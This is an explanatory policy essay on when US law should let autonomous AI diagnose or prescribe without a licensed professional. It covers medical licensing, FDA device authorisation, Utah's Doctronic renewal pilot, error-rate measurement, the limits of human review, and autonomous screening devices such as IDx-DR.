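# When the law should let AI systems practise without a licensed professional

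## Licences, medical devices and software that acts alone

Every US state reserves certain acts, such as diagnosing a disease or prescribing a drug, for licensed professionals. Legal permission to perform such an act is called professional authority, and legislatures wrote the rules for granting it with humans in mind. Autonomous AI is software whose decisions take effect without a licensed human reviewing each case first. A legislature that wants to let such software diagnose or prescribe has to decide whether to require a proven error rate, limit the software to a short list of tasks, set conditions that end the permission, or combine these.

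The software is now good enough to make this a practical matter. Microsoft's MAI-DxO works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard published cases, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Hospitals would normally send such patients to specialists, so the gap probably overstates the software's advantage over ordinary care. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center had already found that an AI model diagnosed patients better than doctors in a real-world test, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

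### What a licence does

American medical licensing took its present form in the late nineteenth century. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, University of Pennsylvania, 2026) describes it as a response to a chaotic market of unevenly trained practitioners and dubious remedies. According to *Tell Me Mohr* (Cascade, University of Oregon), West Virginia was the first state to put a genuinely restrictive law into effect. Its 1882 statute let doctors qualify by holding a diploma from a reputable medical college, practising continuously in the state for ten years, or passing an examination before the State Board of Health.

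A doctor named Dent had none of these. He had practised in the town of Newburg for six years and held a diploma from the American Medical Eclectic College of Cincinnati, which the board did not consider reputable. A court fined him $50, and he argued that the state had taken away his livelihood without due process. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in *Dent v. West Virginia* in 1889. Justice Field wrote that anyone may need a doctor, but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill" that a doctor has. Patients therefore have to rely on a licence from an authority that can judge.

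That reasoning rests on what patients cannot find out for themselves, and it applies to software at least as well as to a doctor they do not know. It leaves open what evidence the authority should consider. West Virginia's routes were all proxies, since none measured how often a doctor was wrong. A regulator can test software on thousands of cases before any patient encounters it, so a statute could require direct measurement of its error rate. But a medical education also gives some assurance about cases that no examiner thought to include. Bressman doubts that exam results give the same assurance about AI models, which may answer test questions well and still behave unpredictably in a clinic.

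A licence also limits its holder to certain acts, known as the scope of practice, which statutes often define by exception. Utah's definition of the practice of medicine, reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, covers diagnosing, treating or prescribing for any human condition "by any means or instrumentality". It then excludes most conduct that falls within another health licence, so a nurse or a pharmacist can treat people without unlawfully practising medicine. The definition is deliberately broad because states want wide authority over who delivers care within their borders, as a speaker explains in Healthcare Innovation's *States Putting More Scrutiny on Patient-Facing AI Use Cases*.

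Utah's definition of "diagnose" covers a conclusion drawn from information that another person supplies, whether or not the two meet. A chatbot that asks about symptoms and names the likely disease closely fits that definition. But the definition of medical practice also refers to acts "by an individual", so it is arguable whether software can practise medicine at all, or whether the practitioner is the company or doctor behind it.

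Practising without a licence is a crime, though its severity varies by state. In Utah it is a third degree felony, and the licensing division can also impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation or $2,000 a day, whichever is greater, according to the text on Counsel Stack. It is also a third degree felony in Florida (Florida Statutes, *Penalty for violations*, 2024), but a gross misdemeanour in Minnesota (Minnesota Statutes, *Practicing Without License; Penalty*).

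The Utah Code's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct* covers more than the person who sees the patient. It is unlawful to issue a prescription without prescriptive authority, to help someone else do so, or to knowingly let another use one's own authority except as the law permits. A licence holder who practises beyond her scope commits unprofessional conduct, for which the state can discipline her. Liability is strict in civil and administrative proceedings, so the state need not prove intent or carelessness. Without a statute, licence or waiver that permits the prescribing, a company with very accurate software could therefore be as exposed to liability as one with bad software, and so could a doctor who let it use her authority.

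### Products and practice

A second body of law governs the products that practitioners use. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a manufacturer may market a medical device, while the states decide who may practise. Under the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), the federal food and drug statute does not limit a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device "for any condition or disease" within a legitimate relationship with a patient. The FDA can restrict how a company sells or labels a blood-pressure monitor, but it does not supervise what a doctor concludes from the reading.

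Permission to market a device, or device authorisation, comes by three main routes, which FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* ties to the risk the device presents:

- 510(k) clearance requires the manufacturer to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate.
- De Novo classification is for a novel device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate, and a device that passes can serve as the predicate for later ones, as FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* explains.
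- Premarket approval, the most stringent route, applies to the highest-risk class and requires valid scientific evidence that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

The division between product and practice is easy to apply when the product and the practitioner are different things. Autonomous software is both, because a company builds and markets it and it performs the act that state law reserves for a licence holder. A chatbot intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is a medical device under current FDA frameworks, the lawyer Rachel Sher told Law360, but courts have hardly begun to decide where the line is. Executives of Doctronic, a company whose software renews prescriptions in Utah, consider the software part of the state-regulated practice of medicine, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Bressman, however, interprets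 the FDA's guidance documents to mean that the same software is a device.

The FDA has not yet settled much of this. A spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* that the agency has authorised no AI chatbot. It has authorised narrower autonomous devices, such as those that screen the eyes of people with diabetes. The agency's January 2026 guidance relaxed its requirements for software that supports clinicians' decisions, and many generative tools that suggest diagnoses could now reach clinics without FDA vetting, according to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026).

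Federal device authorisation lets a company market its software but does not change state rules on prescribing. A state waiver cannot exempt the company from federal device law.

### Three ways to renew a prescription

Much of the disagreement is about when a doctor reviews a case, if one does at all. For example, a 34-year-old woman who has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for two years might ask for another three months' supply. Most such requests should be approved. But lisinopril can injure a fetus, so if she has become pregnant since her last prescription, a person or the software should stop the renewal.

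In the most cautious arrangement, the software advises a doctor, who makes the decision. The program reads the patient's record, asks the patient some questions and drafts a prescription renewal, which takes effect only after the doctor signs it. If the program has missed the pregnancy, the doctor can catch the mistake, provided she reads the file even when the draft is her hundredth of the day.

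Alternatively, the software decides and a doctor reviews the case afterwards. A prescription renewal, for example, goes straight to the pharmacy, and the doctor looks at it some days later. By then the patient may have taken several doses, so the doctor can telephone to stop the drug and shorten any harm, but may be too late to prevent it.

Alternatively, the software decides without a doctor reviewing each case, though the company may still audit a sample. If doctors check one renewal in ten, there is a 90% chance that none of them checks this woman's, and the mistake is then found only if she, her pharmacist or another clinician notices it. A regulator can use the sample to estimate how often the software errs, but sampling does very little for patients outside it.

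Software counts as autonomous AI if its decisions take effect before any review of the case, whether or not a review follows. Accounts of actual programmes often fail to distinguish between a programme's stages. The headline of TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes prescribing "without direct human oversight", but two physicians must approve every prescription in the opening stage of Utah's new-treatment pilots, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A licensed physician's name stays on the prescription at every later stage too, so the name does not mean that the physician has seen the case.

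### Entry, scope and revocation

A statute that permits autonomous AI can control it with thresholds, scope limits and revocation triggers. A threshold is a condition the software must meet before it receives authority or before that authority widens. For blood-pressure renewals, that might be a minimum score on several thousand past requests. A scope limit confines the software to certain tasks, patients or drugs, often through a formulary, which is a closed list of what it may prescribe. The limit might allow the software to renew lisinopril for adults at an unchanged dose, but require it to escalate the case to a licensed human whenever the patient could be pregnant. A revocation trigger is a defined event or measurement that suspends, narrows or ends the authority. After one serious injury, for example, a doctor might again have to approve every renewal in advance.

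States already use all three on human doctors, but in proportions that suit humans. Doctors train for years before they can practise, may then practise nearly all of medicine, and usually face board action against their licence only after something has gone wrong. Software is easier to confine, because its maker can block every drug outside a list of twenty, and easier to suspend, because one order can halt every copy on the same day. But the copies also share faults, so a misunderstanding that would affect only one doctor's patients can affect everyone who uses the program.

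The tools can partly substitute for one another. A legislature might accept less evidence at entry if the scope is narrow and the possible injuries are mild. A revocation trigger is a weaker substitute because it works only if someone detects the triggering event.

### Measuring errors

A diagnostic test's sensitivity is the share of diseased people it classifies correctly, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it classifies correctly. The same measures work for prescription renewals if patients for whom the drug has become unsafe are treated as the diseased group. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a renewal and it would be unsafe for 100 of them. If the software stops 90 of those 100 renewals, its sensitivity is 90%. If it renews 855 of the other 900, its specificity is 95%, and 45 people wait for a doctor they did not need. The overall error rate is 5.5%, which counts the ten dangerous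 renewals and the 45 unnecessary waits equally.

Whether 90% is good enough depends on the comparator, which is the person, process or reference standard against which investigators measure the software's errors. Suppose doctors handling similar requests stop 92 of every 100 unsafe renewals, two more than the software. Investigators can set a non-inferiority margin in advance, which is the largest shortfall they will accept. Here they might choose five percentage points.

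The two-point shortfall is within the five-point margin, but that is not enough for the software to pass, because another group of patients would have produced slightly different numbers. If the software and the doctors each faced 100 unsafe requests, a standard 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the results) extends to a shortfall of about ten points, so the software has not met the margin. With 1,000 unsafe requests each and the same percentages, the interval extends only to about 4.5 points, and the software passes. Since only one request in ten is unsafe, the larger trial needs roughly 10,000 requests on each side.

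Utah relies on a simpler figure, the agreement rate (or concordance), which is the share of cases in which a reviewing clinician endorses the software's decision. It is easy to collect because the clinicians are reviewing the cases anyway, but a high rate can be falsely reassuring. If only 20 requests in 1,000 were unsafe, a program that renewed everything would agree with a faultless doctor 98% of the time and catch none of the 20.

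### Five positions

There are five main positions on what the law should require. Some people want a licensed human to make every decision, which is close to the view of the American Medical Association, which prefers the term "augmented intelligence", according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2025). Others would let software perform a task on its own once the FDA had authorised it as a device, having found it safe and effective for that task. Bressman and his colleagues would license AI systems somewhat as states license clinicians, with competence tests before practice and monitoring during it. PYMNTS reports that legislators in Idaho and Iowa have proposed bills that would create a new class of autonomous AI provider, with compulsory audits. Utah suspends particular rules for one product at a time and loosens supervision in stages as the results come in.

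## The case for keeping a licensed human in every decision

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's prescription-renewal software immediately. The signers, eight physicians and three physician assistants, wrote that renewing a prescription may look like an "innocuous task" but that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making" (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Members had learned of the pilot only after it was live. Their chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told ABC News that officials had in effect said the board had no say. The state refused to suspend the pilot because doctors were still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

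The board offered to help find safe uses of AI in medicine and did not ask for a permanent ban. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board in its own letter but went further, calling for every diagnosis, prescription and renewal to remain attributable to a licensed clinician who "meaningfully reviews patient-specific circumstances". John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), takes much the same view. "Physicians must remain responsible for clinical decisions," he said in Nolan's *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (2026).

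### What a doctor might notice

The board argues on clinical grounds that a renewal is when someone should adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without this review may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. Public Citizen adds that laboratory tests may be overdue.

Lisinopril, for example, can raise the level of potassium in the blood dangerously without causing symptoms, so a patient who feels well will truthfully report no side effects. Software with access to his record could notice, as a doctor might, that his last blood test was two years ago, because a rule about overdue tests is easy to write. But Whyte told Nolan that even routine care requires "the ability to recognize when something isn't routine at all". Software escalates the cases its designers expected to be difficult,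 while a doctor may also notice things nobody thought to write a rule about, such as that a patient has lost a lot of weight or that his daughter now answers all the questions.

Patients also leave things out because they forget, are embarrassed, or don't realise that a herbal remedy counts as a drug. An examination can reveal some of what they omit, such as swollen ankles or a tremor.

However, all of this depends on the doctor seeing the patient. A doctor who approves renewals on a screen cannot see the patient's ankles, and works mostly from what the software has collected. In the first phase of Utah's pilot, the doctor is one of Doctronic's physicians, so she has probably never met the patient. The argument therefore supports regular visits more strongly than a signature on every renewal. A statute could require a yearly visit and let software renew the drug in between.

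### Who answers for a mistake

A doctor who signs a dangerous prescription can lose her licence and has to live with any harm it causes, so she has reason to look again at a doubtful case. Public Citizen wrote that "no AI system assumes professional ethical duties." It also fears that injured patients will struggle to find out who was responsible, because some vendors protect themselves by contract and patients may not be able to get the records they need.

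A company can still be made to pay for injuries. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its software, according to Nolan, and a state can end its permission to operate. The company therefore has a strong reason to limit the total number of injuries, though this differs from a doctor's concern for the patient in front of her. The doctor's accountability only protects patients if she has time to act on it. If she has 20 seconds per case, her signature mainly determines whom the state will blame. Public Citizen asks for records of what the software relied on, what it recommended and how the clinician responded. The first two would be just as useful to an investigator if no clinician had been involved.

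Whyte also argues that a small error rate can do real harm at scale. Doctronic said its software matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, and it expected tens of thousands of patients in its first year. In 50,000 renewals, the software and clinicians would disagree in 400 cases, though the clinician could be the one who is wrong. But a thousand doctors with a 0.8% error rate would also make 400 mistakes in 50,000 renewals, so scale alone isn't an argument against the software.

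An AI system's mistakes are distributed differently from doctors' mistakes. One doctor forgets kidney tests and another misses a drug interaction, but each affects only her own patients. If a model misjudges a particular combination of drugs, every patient it treats who takes that combination gets the same wrong answer. A human reviewer can catch the mistake, unless she would make the same one. However, a shared fault is easier to notice, and the company can correct it for everyone at once. The argument for human review is therefore strongest where harm takes a long time to appear, because many patients may have taken the drugs before anyone sees the pattern.

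### What the AMA now asks for

The AMA's position has become more complicated during 2026. In June its House of Delegates adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker", according to an AMA press release. At the same meeting, delegates told the association to seek laws for autonomous and semi-autonomous tools, as Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. Such tools would need auditable data showing they are safe and effective, and would have to "be used at the direction of the treating physician".

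A doctor could direct software to renew blood-pressure drugs for all her stable patients without reviewing each request, much as a standing order lets a nurse give vaccines. If that counts as direction, the AMA wants a responsible physician for every patient, which is a weaker requirement than a human in every decision. The delegates also ordered a study of proposals to license autonomous AI.

In August the AMA published a framework on the physician's role, which holds that patients will continue to need the "synthesis, discernment, and accountability that technology alone cannot" provide. "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop," Whyte said in Owens's *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). By October the AMA had a framework under which agentic AI, meaning software that carries out a series of steps by itself, could earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce,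 *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, 2026). A month later it announced a policy, described in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. These positions are compatible if software can take on more tasks as the evidence improves while the licence stays with people.

The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, is plainer. It holds that AI "should not replace physician decision-making".

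### Laws that require a person

Several states have already written some version of this view into law, mostly for mental health care and insurance.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may not let AI "make independent therapeutic decisions" or communicate therapeutically with clients, but AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. The ban on AI acting alone applies however low its error rate is.

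Nevada's AB 406, also from 2025, prohibits companies from offering an AI system specifically programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. It also prohibits them from representing that their system can provide such care. The first prohibition is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that people use as a therapist.

California has taken a narrower approach. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers may not let software "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional competent in the clinical issues has to make that decision and consider the patient's own history, though insurers may still use software to help. The AMA's June policy similarly opposes replacing physician review of coverage with AI. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from using terms or design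 features that imply a licensed human is providing the care, but it doesn't prevent software from giving the same advice without implying that.

Pennsylvania is trying to get a similar result from an older law. In May 2026 it sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk to fictional characters, for practising medicine without a licence under the state's Medical Practice Act, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). A state investigator had told a chatbot called Emilie about feeling sad and empty. The character's description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient", as New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. The state alleges that Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake Pennsylvania licence number. It wants a court to stop such characters from posing as professionals and giving medical advice, according to the Shapiro Administration.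 The false title is the easier part of the case, but a ruling on that alone would have little bearing on a product like Doctronic, which tells patients that they are dealing with AI.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Every law that requires review relies on the reviewer to notice when the software is wrong. But Public Citizen itself warns that employers in busy settings press professionals to approve AI output quickly, until supervision becomes "rubber-stamp approval".

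ProPublica reported in 2023, from internal documents, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments, but a licensed doctor formally made every decision. The doctors spent about 100 hours in total, whereas five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours.

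Reviewers who take their time also miss errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with classifications that supposedly came from an AI system, some deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80% and 20% correctly. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a good product's would be, which should have made the radiologists more suspicious. A doctor who has approved 200 sound renewals in a row has less reason to suspect that the next one is dangerous.

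Doctors also reject or ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave doctors difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now old, but *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in a BMJ journal, also describes AI systems outperforming people who have access to the same systems. It adds that such tests don't cover the breadth of clinical practice.

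In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla conclude that human review may make care worse. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also does better than the two together. Suppose software makes two mistakes in 100 cases and a doctor catches one of them. If she also wrongly overturns three of the 98 correct decisions, the total rises from two mistakes to four.

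But those four mistakes aren't equally serious. In prescription renewals, a doctor who wrongly stops a request usually causes a delay, and it may be reasonable to accept three delays to prevent one injury. Emanuel and Khosla's argument is more persuasive for diagnosis, where overruling a correct answer can lead to the wrong treatment. It also depends on the software being better than doctors at the task. For renewals, Public Citizen points out that the published support has come largely from simulations, company-authored preprints and internal comparisons. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the University of California, San Francisco physician finds another reason for caution in medicine's long experience with quality improvement, which measures structures, processes and outcomes. Prescribing what a guideline recommends is a process, and a high score on it doesn't establish that patients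 end up healthier.

Whyte replied to the essay that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which he called "an art". This argument is awkward for the AMA, because if interpreting a test isn't practising medicine, it is hard to see why the law should reserve it for doctors.

Human review may also get worse with time. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish endoscopists before and after their clinics began using AI to spot precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which they found at least one growth fell from 28% to 22% after the clinics adopted it. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the drop. Public Citizen cites deskilling as a danger of relying on AI, while Emanuel and Khosla, on the other side of the debate, cite it as a reason to expect that doctors will fall further behind AI.

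A statute could at least require regulators to measure whether review works. Public Citizen wants boards to require records of when clinicians override the software. But a low override rate could mean either that the software is excellent or that nobody is reading the files. Airport security agencies address the same problem by inserting images of fictitious weapons into the X-ray queue and counting how many the screeners catch. A medical board could similarly add renewals known to be unsafe to the reviewers' queue, with a safeguard to stop any that a reviewer approved.

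### Patients who cannot get an appointment

Doctronic's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, argue that delays from human review are dangerous. "The status quo is the biggest risk," they wrote in a post quoted by Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. They say that 125,000 people die each year because they don't take their medication as prescribed, and that the right comparison is with patients who run out of a drug because they can't renew it in time.

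They have a commercial interest in this argument, and the figure overstates what their product could do. People also stop taking drugs because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, and faster renewals would do little for them. But the comparison is fair for a patient whose tablets run out on Friday and whose doctor has no appointment for three weeks. An imperfect check may well be safer for her than a gap in treatment. Requiring a doctor to approve the renewal remotely would be a small burden on her if one were available within hours, but that approval protects her less the faster doctors have to work to keep the queue short.

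Renewal software does much less for people who have no clinician, because it can only continue a prescription that a licensed professional has already written. To help someone with undiagnosed high blood pressure, software would have to make the diagnosis and choose the first drug. These patients have the greatest need for access, but the board's objection is also strongest in their case, because no clinician has ever examined them for the condition.

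## Device authorisation as the threshold

Diabetes can damage the retina (diabetic retinopathy) long before a patient notices a loss of sight, so doctors recommend a yearly eye examination. About half of Americans with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year, the FDA official Malvina Eydelman said in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*. In April 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which checks photographs taken at a primary care clinic for retinopathy without a clinician reading them.

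IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic system that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine, is still the best precedent for making device authorisation the threshold. A legislature that used this threshold wouldn't have to design its own test. It could let software do whatever its authorisation describes, for the patients the authorisation covers, and leave federal reviewers to assess the evidence.

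### The trial behind IDx-DR

For *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. None had previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. The software then either prompted staff to take better pictures or reported whether it had detected more than mild retinopathy.

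IDx paid for the study, and Michael Abràmoff was the company's founder and president, according to University of Iowa Research Park (2018). To limit the company's influence, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and withheld the results from IDx until the data were final.

The trial compared the software with a much better examination than most patients get. Certified photographers dilated each patient's pupils, took wide stereoscopic photographs and scanned the thickness of the retina. Three expert readers at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs, and the majority decided. The trial therefore measured how often the software's results differed from something close to the truth. It couldn't show whether the software was better than an ordinary eye doctor, because no eye doctors took part. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists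 found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, measured against the same grading standard. That suggests the software would have compared well, but those studies involved different patients.

Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. The paper's main figures are a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which partly correct for the recruitment of extra high-risk patients. The investigators had set goals of 85% and 82.5% in advance, after discussing them with the FDA.

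The confidence interval for IDx-DR's sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the 85% goal. The trial had to rule out, statistically, a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. A statute that borrowed the 85% figure would have to specify whether it applied to the measured result or to the lower end of the interval, because IDx-DR would pass only if it applied to the measured result.

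The software produced a result for 96.1% of the people whom the reading centre could grade. Ten of the 33 without a result had the disease, so a clinic can't treat a missing result as a negative one. Another 40 people had no grade from the reading centre. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Black participants made up 47% of those with missing results and 28% of those with complete results, although the paper reports no significant difference by race.

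Suppose 1,000 people get a result and 120 of them have more than mild retinopathy, about the share in a later trial of a rival product. At the rates in the IDx-DR trial, the software would detect 105 cases and miss 15. It would also refer 82 people unnecessarily, so 44% of its referrals would be mistaken. Of the 813 people it cleared, about one in 54 would have more than mild retinopathy.

The missed cases were mostly the milder ones. The software caught all 16 people with the most advanced form, in which fragile new blood vessels grow on the retina. It missed three of the 19 cases in which a thickness scan showed swelling at the centre of the retina. The software doesn't use that scan.

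An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the ten-point fall partly to a stricter reference standard, and partly to photographs taken by novices and patients who had not been preselected. A regulator who relied on the laboratory score would have expected about four missed cases per 1,000 people instead of 15.

### What the authorisation allows

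The FDA authorised IDx-DR for a much narrower use than diagnosing eye disease. The agency's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces on a page titled *IDx-DR*, limits the software to adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. Clinics may use it with only one camera model, the Topcon NW400. They should refer patients with a positive result to an eye specialist and advise those with a negative result to test again later. If the software gives no result, the clinic must retest or refer the patient.

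IDx-DR can't prescribe or treat anything. The label tells physicians to review the software's results and advise patients on referral, so a clinician still deals with the patient but doesn't need to look at the retina. The label also warns that the software doesn't screen for glaucoma or any other disease. In the trial, it failed to flag six people with a possible sign of glaucoma and 13 with possible signs of macular degeneration. An eye doctor might have noticed these while looking for retinopathy.

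The FDA accepted the risk of missed cases partly because retinopathy progresses slowly, so a repeat test can still find it in time. It also expected patients to keep seeing their eye doctors, who would catch some of the software's mistakes. But the device is most useful to people who don't see an eye doctor. A patient who skips her eye appointment because the clinic told her she is fine loses one of the protections the FDA relied on.

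The decision created a new category of device, with conditions known as special controls that every later product in it must meet. The rule, 21 CFR 886.1100, covers prescription software that screens eye images for retinal disease, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The controls, which appear in Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device*, require a manufacturer to:

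- document the algorithm, analyse how it could fail and manage cybersecurity
- test accuracy under the expected conditions of use, and report it with confidence intervals
- measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera
- provide training, and test its effect on the people who use the device
- describe in advance how much technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness
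- publish the trial results on the label, with a warning that the device gives only a screening diagnosis

The rule requires manufacturers to measure sensitivity and specificity but sets no minimum for either. The FDA judges for each product whether the figures are good enough.

### Later eye devices

Three more companies have entered the category through 510(k) clearance. The FDA cleared Eyenuk's EyeArt in August 2020, AEYE Health's AEYE-DS in November 2022 and iHealthscreen's iPredict-DR in July 2026. Including new versions of these products, the category now has eight authorisations, all in the same narrow field.

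AEYE-DS needs only one photograph per eye and also works with a handheld camera. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), many of whose authors work for the company, reports three trials covering about 900 different people, some of whom took part in two. In the first trial, sensitivity was 93% and specificity 91%, against goals of 82% and 87%. The lower ends of the confidence intervals were also above the goals, whereas for IDx-DR only the measured sensitivity had exceeded the goal of 85%. AEYE's 82% was therefore harder to pass than IDx-DR's 85%.

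Tying the software to a particular camera slows improvement. The maker of IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, developed a version that takes one photograph per eye with a cheaper handheld camera. This camera covers less of the retina and gives less contrast, so results from the old one might not carry over. The company ran another trial at eight primary care sites in 2023. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the trial and calls the product LumineticsGo. The handheld version isn't among the eight authorisations.

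### From authorisation to treatment

Clinics also needed a way to charge for the test. Since January 2021 they have been able to bill under code 92229, which Anthem's *Clinical UM Guideline* defines as "point-of-care autonomous analysis and report". The two neighbouring codes cover images read by clinical staff or a physician. Medicare has since set a national rate for the autonomous test, according to Digital Diagnostics.

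The eye-care magazine CRST (2026) credits the code with helping to move autonomous retinal software from pilot trials to "broad deployment". Tsontcho Ianchulev, who wrote the article, also co-wrote the AEYE paper. According to that paper, IDx-DR and EyeArt account for less than 0.1% of American screenings. AEYE has an interest in making its rivals look unsuccessful, but other evidence also points to low use. Sylvia's *AI imaging helps enhance early diabetic retinopathy detection and improve patient outcomes* (2024) reports that a study of code 92229 in a database of more than 107 million patients found slow adoption. Fewer than 5% of the diabetic patients had any eye imaging, and AI accounted for very little of it, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy*.

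The maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Use could still be low if most of those clinics test few patients. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues blame the older systems' design for low use. IDx-DR needs several good photographs, which they say can take up to 30 minutes, and about a quarter of patients need drops to dilate their pupils. A busy clinic may find it easier to send patients elsewhere.

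Many more patients complete the eye test when clinics offer it on the spot. In the *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop*, the researcher Risa Wolf said that autonomous AI raised screening rates from 49% to 95% in a paediatric setting, where the patients were younger than those for whom the FDA had authorised IDx-DR. She also described a randomised trial that compared the usual instruction to see an eye doctor with an AI examination during the visit, which gave a result in ten minutes.

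A less accurate test can find more disease if more patients take it. Suppose again that 120 people in 1,000 have the disease. If half the patients came, an eye doctor who never made a mistake would find 60 of the 120. The software would find more than 60 once it tested about six patients in ten. Its advantage is larger in smaller health systems and low-income urban populations, where only 30–40% of patients have a yearly examination, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*.

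But a referral helps only those who act on it. In a Rwandan trial called RAIDERS, AI screening identified 275 people who needed a specialist. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI in retinopathy care, reports that 39.6% of those who waited for a human to grade their images attended, and that giving people the result immediately raised this only to 51.5%.

If the 105 people correctly referred in the earlier example behaved like the Rwandans who got immediate results, 51 of them would never reach a specialist, more than three times the number the software missed. Raising its sensitivity from 87% to 97% would add about 12 correct referrals, but only about six of those patients would see a specialist. American patients may attend more reliably, but the FDA's accuracy test doesn't measure whether they do. A state could require clinics to book the appointment before the patient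 leaves.

### Two European devices

Europe has let software act alone on tasks where a mistake can do harm more quickly. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has had the CE mark since 2022, which allows it to be sold in the European Union. It writes the final report on a chest X-ray only if it finds nothing abnormal, and leaves every other image to a radiologist. A hospital first runs it on old X-rays, then has radiologists check its new reports, and only then lets it report alone. The dangerous mistake is to clear an image that shows disease, because no radiologist will look at it. ChestLink therefore has to meet a very high confidence threshold to clear an image, so radiologists still read many normal X-rays.

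DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions. Hospitals can use it to discharge patients without a dermatologist's review if their lesions look harmless. If a discharged patient's lesion is actually a melanoma, it can spread within months, so a test the following year may come too late. DERM obtained a CE mark in the EU's highest risk class in 2025. That year, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommended it for use in the National Health Service for three years while hospitals gather more evidence, particularly on people with black or brown skin. The recommendation is provisional until 2028, whereas the FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR has no end date.

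### When the software asks the questions

A retinal photograph has a correct grade, or at least one that three experts can vote on, but an open conversation has neither. Suppose a man with heart failure mentions that he has been sleeping in his armchair. A cardiologist would suspect fluid on his lungs and ask whether he gets breathless lying down. Software that asks about his mattress instead may miss the relevant symptom. Even with the right facts, one good cardiologist might raise his diuretic dose while another might want to see him that day, so an examiner can't simply mark one answer correct.

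So far the FDA has avoided most of this problem by limiting the software's discretion. In December 2025 it cleared a product from the startup UpDoc that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Patients report their glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software tells them how much insulin to take. But a clinician first sets the starting and maximum doses and the formula for changing them, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*.

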